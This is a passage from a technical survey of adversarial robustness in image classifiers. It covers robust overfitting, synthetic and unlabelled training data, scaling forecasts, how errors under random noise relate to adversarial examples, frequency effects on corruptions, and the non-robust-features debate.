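The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Using 1,000 held-back training images to decide when to stop gave nearly the same result as using the test set. Early stopping also changed how several years of research should be judged. TRADES, a later method that penalises a network for changing its predictions under attack, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which looked like a large advance on plain adversarial training. With the same network and the same attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point. The TRADES result also came from a network stopped early, and that network's robust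 accuracy fell when training continued.

Other common ways to reduce overfitting did no better than early stopping. Using a smaller network, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy with early stopping. Full training gave 44.8% with weight decay, 51.2% with random patches of the training images covered, and 50.9% with pairs of images blended. Only extra images clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 of them, robust accuracy peaked at 59.8%, but it fluctuated a lot and averaged 52.9% over the last few passes.

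Robust overfitting is also separate from double descent. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found that robust error showed double descent too, but training for too long made the network less robust at every width.

Two recent papers try to explain what goes wrong late in training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, point to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but a car's wheels also raise the network's score for "truck". Late in training, when the loss on attacked training images is already low, the network can lower it further by ignoring wheels and relying on details found only on cars. It then has more trouble classifying new images under attack. Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the features behind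 different classes. It was largest when robust accuracy peaked, on pass 108 of 200, and had shrunk considerably by the end.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) look at the training images instead. They trained 60 robust copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and stopped training each copy when its performance peaked. All 60 failed on 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for an even smaller design and 1,559 for a much larger one. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, confident labels on such images make the network memorise noise, which eventually outweighs the robust features it has learned.

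This would also explain why, when one network is trained on another's predictions, a highly robust teacher sometimes makes its student less robust. According to Lee and Chung, this happens when the teacher is confident about images that the student can't learn, because the student then has to memorise them. A teacher that is uncertain about those images doesn't cause this problem.

A network could drop shared features and memorise difficult images at the same time, so both explanations could be true. Lee and Chung conclude that their images are not simply corrupt, because larger networks learn many of them. That argument doesn't cover the 1,559 images that even the large networks never learned, some of which may be mislabelled or too blurred to recognise.

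### Network size and the law of robustness

If larger networks can learn more images robustly, a lack of data can't be the only obstacle. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness is a theorem that connects network size and the amount of data. It uses a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2, so a small $L$ limits how much an attacker can change the output by making a small change to the input.

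The law applies to networks whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. For $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each, such a network needs many more than $nd$ parameters to keep $L$ small, but only about $n$ to fit the labels. For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, $nd$ is about 154 million. That figure is a rough guide at best, because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways and the law makes assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

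The law of robustness concerns the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to attacks on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up that question. Let $s^2$ be the part of the squared error that comes from noise in the labels, which no network can avoid on new data. Let $\hat R_0$ be a network's squared error on its clean training data, and let $\rho$ be the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget. They prove that

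$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\;\ge\;s^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2$$

An attack can move a smooth network's output by at most $L\rho$, so if the network fits its training data closely, its error on attacked training data is also low. Its error on new data is at least $s^2$. For example, if $s^2=0.25$, $\hat R_0=0.01$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust training error is at most 0.04, and the gap to the error on new data is at least 0.21.

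Without an attack, $\rho$ is zero and the bound rises to 0.24. So the inequality describes ordinary overfitting to noisy labels, which persists under attack, and doesn't explain why robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy.

More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower limit on $L$ that grows as $n^{1/d}$, the same rate earlier work found for fitting the training data. The limit holds for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, but it is very weak for images because $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004 for 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. When they consider only networks with a small error, the limit also depends on the attacker's budget.

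### Adding images without labels

Robustness may not require many labels, which are expensive to collect. Resisting an attack means giving the same answer for an image and for every image close to it, and a network can learn to do this from unlabelled images.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then adversarially train a new network on both sets. In the Gaussian model, they prove that this method needs only as many labels as clean accuracy requires, although it still needs as many inputs as before, up to a constant factor.

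In the worked example, one labelled input gives a classifier with 99.99% clean accuracy but 2% robust accuracy. That classifier labels four more inputs correctly almost every time, and averaging all five then gives 95% robust accuracy from a single true label. The proof allows for much worse guesses. As long as the guessed labels are right clearly more often than wrong, the average still points towards $\theta$, and its noise shrinks as inputs are added.

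For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images, choosing those that a classifier rated most similar to the ten classes and leaving out any close to a test image. Compared with TRADES without the extra pictures, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The pictures improved robust accuracy only in combination with adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on the same combined set of 550,000 images had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

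SVHN offers a direct test of how much the labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images have true labels that researchers can hide.

| Training images (SVHN, $\varepsilon=4/255$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all the gain came from the extra images rather than from labels. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than all 50,000 labels without them. Returns diminished, with the first 100,000 extra images giving about half the benefit of 500,000. Altering the existing training images, which greatly improves clean accuracy, gave essentially no improvement in robustness.

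Pretraining is another way to bring in outside data when a task has few images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks on six datasets. It fine-tunes each network adversarially in several ways, then tests it on attacks and corruptions that were mostly absent from training. Convolutional networks pretrained without attacks on large labelled datasets often did best when there was enough computing power to retrain the whole network for 50 passes. With less computing power, adversarially pretrained networks did clearly better.

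### Images from diffusion models

Researchers next turned to synthetic training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The first four rows are from a comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the last is from Bartoldson and colleagues. The two numbers in each network's name are its depth and width.

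| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks with more images also trained for longer, and the last two are larger, so the extra images don't explain all of the improvement. Even so, the effect is striking, because the diffusion models that generated the images learned only from CIFAR-10 and had no additional information about what cats or ships look like. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

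Researchers haven't established why this works. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic synthetic images gave better results. But Huang and colleagues suggest that realism may not be the main reason, since earlier research found synthetic images easier to classify than real ones. They also found that networks trained with synthetic images needed fewer independent directions in their internal representation to tell the classes apart.

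Which images are added may also matter more than how many. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) kept mainly the extra images that a network was least sure how to classify, plus a share of easier ones. They reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data. On SVHN, a tenth of the synthetic images was enough, and total running time fell to about a quarter.

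Huang and colleagues also use the internal representation of an image that the diffusion model forms while removing noise. During adversarial training, they have the classifier predict both the label and this representation from the attacked image. Without synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 50 million synthetic images and a vision transformer, robust accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.0%. On ImageNet, with 4 million synthetic images and an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 54.3% to 56.4% for a convolutional network.

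Learning from noisy images doesn't by itself explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of the same design trained on noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which was lower than with no second target. But on CIFAR-10, the method adds less than a percentage point when there are plenty of synthetic images. Its best result in 2026 was below the 73.7% achieved in 2024 by a network trained on six times as many synthetic images.

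### How far scaling can go

To predict what more data and larger networks would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula like those for ordinary learning curves:

$$\text{loss}(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with infinitely many of both. Worse images raise $B$ and $E$. The fitted value of $E$ is 0.48 for images statistically identical to real ones and 0.56 for images from one of the better generators.

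With good images, the formula implies that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. Given a hundred times more computing power, the network should be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. By following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% robust accuracy with 79 million parameters. The previous best method had reached 70.7% with 267 million parameters and at least as much computing power for training.

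The long-range forecast is much less encouraging, because the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching the study's estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The study's best network took a little over $10^{21}$. The forecast therefore extrapolates the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same training method and type of network throughout, so a better method could make the estimate irrelevant.

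The figure for human performance comes from a small test in which three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5% if they classified all the other attacked images correctly. Because the attacks targeted the network, this is an estimate of how well people can recognise those particular images, not how well they would resist attacks designed to fool them.

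Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four participants could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. No amount of training data should make a network give the original label for these images. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, were still recognisable to people, but the network misclassified them.

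## How errors in random noise imply adversarial examples

Networks misclassify some photos covered in random noise, as well as adversarial examples, in which the change to the photo is much smaller. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both failures come from the same set of misclassified images, which random noise produces occasionally and an attacker finds by searching. If so, a network that makes even a few mistakes in heavy noise should also misclassify an image very close to the clean photo. This is the strongest case for treating fragility to attack and fragility to one kind of distribution shift as a single problem.

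### Volume and distance

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each brightness value. The error set $E$ consists of all the points that the network gets wrong. Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ adds an independent random number to every brightness value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a clean photo $x_0$, two quantities describe how the network fails nearby:

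$$\mu=\Pr\big[x_0+\text{noise}\in E\big]\qquad d=\min_{x\in E}\|x-x_0\|_2$$

The error rate in noise, $\mu$, measures the volume of $E$, weighted by how likely noise is to reach each part. The distance $d$ is the length of the smallest successful attack. Both definitions assume that the altered photo keeps its original label.

In general, neither quantity determines the other, because an error set can be large and far away or tiny and close. But they are tied together if the boundary of $E$ is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. $E$ is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. A noisy copy is an error only if the noise moves it at least $d$ towards that surface. In any single direction, the movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so

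$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the bell-curve function from the probit scale. Suppose the error rate is 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

In $n$ dimensions, a noisy copy is typically $\sigma\sqrt n$ away from the clean photo, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the photo than the noisy copies that the network misclassified. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

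High dimension causes the difference because noise moves the image a little in all 3,072 directions, while an attacker moves it only in the one that leads straight to the boundary. Geometrically, the noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere of radius 5.54 centred on the original image. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to any flat cut through its centre, so a flat boundary that cuts off just 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions resist random noise better than attacks by a factor proportional to $\sqrt n$.

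### A bound for any error set

The boundaries of a neural network aren't flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for error sets of any shape. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a photo are errors, then

$$\Pr\big[\text{a noisy copy lies within }t\text{ of }E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

For any model with $\mu$ below ½, the right-hand side reaches ½ at $t=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value. If $\mu$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.40. The bound is exact when the errors fill a half-space, so at the same error rate, errors in a region of any other shape can't be farther from the noisy copies.

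The bound applies to the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, not to the distance from the clean photo. A network could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 photo and wrong about everything beyond. At $\sigma=0.1$, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.17 from an error, but the clean photo would be 5.71 from one. To infer ordinary adversarial examples from the noise error rate, we need evidence that real decision boundaries are roughly flat near clean photos.

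Other theorems of this kind start from the distribution of the photos themselves and assume that each class is spread smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on three image datasets. They found that each class occupies a tiny share of the space, and that this share shrinks as resolution rises, so these theorems no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Zhao also concludes that such theorems probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. The bound that Ford and colleagues use avoids this problem because its bell curve describes the added noise.

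Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks become less visible at higher resolution. They trained networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, the average squared change per brightness value needed for a 90% success rate was roughly 6 to over 20 times smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. But the largest images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the change grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.5. The attacker could make each change smaller mainly because there were more values to change.

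### How closely real networks follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test photo, they found the noise scale $\sigma$ at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most photos, the distance $d$ to the error they found was close to $2.33\,\sigma$. Adversarial examples were therefore about as near as they would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise, so explaining them did not require an oddly shaped boundary.

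Individual photos can deviate from the line. In one example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024.

For all five networks tested, the distances from noisy images to the nearest errors were also close to the largest that the isoperimetric bound allows. Errors could therefore be much farther from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. At $\sigma=0.6$, a network's error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for a typical noisy image to be more than 5 away from an error.

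Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report results in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that seem at first to contradict this. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found successful attacks on about 90% of the test images. For each of these, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. They conclude that random noise is a very poor way to detect adversarial examples.

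The disagreement is mostly about how much noise to add. For random changes of length up to $\delta$ and a flat boundary at distance $d$, Sutton and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\frac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 dimensions and random changes five times as long as the attack, this bound is below $10^{-27}$. In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise is 24 times as long as the attack, and the bound rises to about 3%, consistent with the 1% error rate. So the same flat boundary predicts both results. A network that passes a test with moderate noise may still have adversarial examples, while errors in heavy noise suggest that they exist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar contrast in linear regression, where the extra error from random changes vanishes as the dimension grows but the extra error from attacks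 doesn't.

With random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's, though, 41% of the images were misclassified at least once. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest error, less than 0.02% would be expected, even with 2,000 attempts. The attack searched along one direction, so it may have missed closer errors. If the nearest error were a little under two-thirds as far away as the one the attack found, a flat boundary would also give about 41%.

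Curved boundaries are another possibility. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest boundary. They then searched for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. This counts against the old idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets.

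It also shows that a single half-space is too simple, because moving parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it. But the formula can still be roughly right when there are many boundaries. Suppose fifty perpendicular flat boundaries surround a photo at equal distances, and noise with $\sigma=0.1$ crosses at least one of them 1% of the time. Each boundary is then 0.35 away, compared with 0.23 for a single boundary, so the formula would be wrong by a factor of only about 1.5.

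### Training on noise and training on attacks

If noise and attacks expose the same errors, training against either should help with both. Noise augmentation adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images. Ford and colleagues found that noise augmentation and adversarial training both increased the noise scale that networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise augmentation had more effect on the noise scale, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the linear prediction, because its errors were farther away than would be expected from its performance in noise.

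The formula suggests why noise augmentation is a weak defence. At $\sigma=0.1$, doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Random training noise would hardly ever hit the remaining errors, so it provides little information about how to remove them, whereas an attack searches for them directly.

Errors on images with random noise are hard to remove, even by training on such images. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of scale 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test accuracy under adversarial attack. Ford and colleagues still found that training with noise moderately increased resistance to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found no significant increase on their CIFAR-10 tasks,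 and a large loss of accuracy.

The link between noise and attacks also makes accuracy in noise an easy check on proposed defences. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, appeared to work only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them in noise would have given early reason to doubt them.

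A network can also do badly in noise yet resist small adversarial changes. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes to each pixel, but it was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise of scale 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had learned to round pixels to black or white, which undoes small changes but not large ones. The formula doesn't apply to this network because its boundary is far from flat.

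### Why fog and contrast behave differently

Gaussian noise is only one kind of corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severity levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | Blurring filter | AutoAugment |
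|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both raised average accuracy on corrupted images, but they made networks much less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, Ford and colleagues measured an accuracy of 85.7% for an ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise augmentation.

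Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of image frequencies. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Most of a photo's strength is in its low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first. Blur also removes fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

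An ordinary network relies heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained one on ImageNet photos with all but the highest frequencies removed, and it was still right more than half the time, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. Training with noise or attacks makes such detail unreliable, so the network depends more on broad patterns. It then handles corruptions of fine detail better and corruptions of broad patterns worse.

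They tested this explanation by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, all with the same total strength. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. The blurring filter in the table provides more direct evidence. It removes high frequencies before the image reaches the network and produced the same pattern of gains and losses without any noise or attacks in training.

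Yin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on low-frequency noise, using random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network had become less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but can't ignore the broad patterns that carry most of the information in a photo.

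A more varied set of alterations worked better. AutoAugment transforms the training images using a mixture of operations learned to maximise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness changes to keep the test fair. This version beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation, though it protected less against noise than noise augmentation did. Networks can therefore gain some resistance to noise without losing accuracy on foggy images.

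Attacks on an ordinary network contain far more high-frequency change than a natural photo does, but after adversarial training the successful attacks shift to lower frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) confirmed this by swapping frequency bands between clean and attacked images. The attack's middle and high bands caused the errors in ordinary networks, while its low and middle bands caused them in adversarially trained ones. Filtering out fine detail is a poor defence because an attacker can use the remaining frequencies.

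### What later work changed

The early comparisons used networks adversarially trained with an attack budget of 8/255. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that this budget is far too large for handling corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 averaged 74.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 73.8% with a budget of 8/255 and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy so much that it cancels the gain. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training helped by at most about one point.

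Kireev and colleagues also found that noise augmentation can fit one noise level too closely. In high dimensions, noise of a fixed scale puts nearly all the training images at the same distance from the clean ones, and training does nothing to keep the loss low at shorter distances. A network trained with noise of scale 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that scale, and did worse with less noise. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch largely solved the problem and raised average accuracy on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. (Some of the test corruptions are themselves noise, which favours this method.)

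Networks trained with noise can also be sensitive to its exact form. One ImageNet network in the study by Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate on the heaviest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 10% on the published version of the same test, whose images had been saved as JPEG files, a change that people can hardly see.

None of these adjustments fixed the poor performance in fog. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training, noise augmentation and a penalty on the network's gradients all still reduced accuracy on fog and contrast changes. Errors in fog therefore seem largely separate from the errors that noise and attacks share. Taori and colleagues also found almost no link between resistance to attacks and robustness to natural shifts.

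Other work supports parts of the frequency account but also shows its limits. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that even mild fog could reduce accuracy by up to 70% on tasks where texture identifies the class. The networks had learned low-frequency patterns as shortcuts, and removing those frequencies recovered up to 40%. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports the reverse trade-off. A training schedule that introduced fine detail late made a network more robust to fog, frost, brightness and contrast changes, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions.

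A preference for low frequencies isn't enough to make a network robust to noise. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights pushed a network towards low frequencies. As expected, the network did better on low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster than an ordinary network's under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise disturbs low frequencies too, and the paper suggests that the penalty had removed redundant features that could have compensated.

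## Competing explanations of adversarial examples

The error-set argument of Ford and colleagues uses how often a network fails in heavy noise to predict how close an adversarial example will be to the original input. It does not explain why the network makes those errors. The three main proposed explanations are faint but predictive patterns in the data, the lack of training data away from real images, and the crowding of many features into few dimensions inside the network. Each has different implications for natural distribution shifts.

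### Non-robust features

Suppose photos of cows contain a faint pattern that raises half of the 3,072 brightness values by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowers the other half by the same amount. Photos of camels contain the reverse. Each value also varies by about 0.2 for unrelated reasons, so nobody can see the pattern. A network that adds up all the values with the right signs still classifies 99.7% of new photos correctly. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can replace the pattern with the opposite one at twice the strength, which makes the network wrong nearly every time.

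Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such patterns non-robust features. For them, a feature is any function $g$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]>0\quad\text{but}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

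so it agrees with the label on average until an attacker intervenes. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, more data removes the weakness. Here it doesn't, because the pattern is really there.

Non-robust features need not be spurious. The fine texture of a camel's coat may predict the label "camel" in every distribution, even if a small perturbation can easily make it indicate another class. Grass behind a cow is a spurious feature, but it is hard to disguise with a small perturbation. Non-robust features also differ from chance patterns in a small training set, because they still predict the label on new samples from the same distribution.

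To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then attacked its training images. They changed each image slightly until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

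In a second version, the target followed a fixed rule, so all dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned what people see in these pictures would misclassify almost every normal test image.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal test images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
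| Attacked, target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Only the attack links these training images to their new labels in a way that carries over to normal images, so it must have added something that also occurs in real cats. The fixed-rule version matters because an attack might also add a little visible evidence for the target class. That evidence could help when the labels are random, but under the fixed rule it would have to outweigh the whole visible dog.

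The account also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

But training on some adversarial examples doesn't help a new network classify normal images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for image changes that fool one network but not ten others trained the same way. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a fresh network 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD attacks fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his attacks, the new network scored 2.5% on normal test images, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD. It had learned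 to give the visible objects the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause, and that fixing such bugs would not remove the features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is by checking whether an attack on one network also changes the predictions of four others. On ordinary networks, many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs specific to one network, while stronger attacks mostly changed features that the networks shared. The bugs were also easier to undo. A random flip, crop, small rotation and colour change restored the correct label for 86% of the images attacked in Nakkiran's way, compared with 4.5% of those attacked with PGD. The comparison across networks counts any weakness they all share as a feature of the data, so it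 may overstate the role of features.

A different objection concerns what "useful" means. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied four kinds of training, three of which don't use labels, to images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that each method reached with the original images, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to training with labels. That makes them less like real properties of objects, but a classifier trained with labels is no safer as a result.

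In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust network. Much of that robustness disappears under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their explanation is that the images still contained non-robust features.

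Whether non-robust features survive a natural shift depends on the shift. A faint pattern in an animal's coat might survive a change of country but not a blurrier lens. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained on attacked images scored 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean and corrupted images.

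| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training helped with corrupted images in four of the five datasets. This fits the idea that non-robust features raise accuracy on familiar data but fail when image quality drops. However, noise, blur and compression specifically destroy faint patterns, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from new hospitals. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered test images, and identifies a set of such images on which robust networks do better.

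### Leaving the data manifold

Nearly every possible list of 3,072 brightness values looks like static when displayed as an image. Real photos occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, and training does little to make a network's outputs sensible anywhere else.

Suppose cows and camels differ in only one direction, with cows at 1 and camels at −1, and real photos don't vary in 3,000 other directions. A linear classifier starts with small random weights in all of them. Training adjusts the weight that matters but leaves the others unchanged, because their inputs are always zero. If the first weight ends up at 1 and the others have a typical size of 0.05, an attacker can reduce a cow's score to zero with a change of length 0.37 spread over the unused directions. An attacker who had to stay on the manifold would need a change of length 1, and would produce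 something halfway between a cow and a camel.

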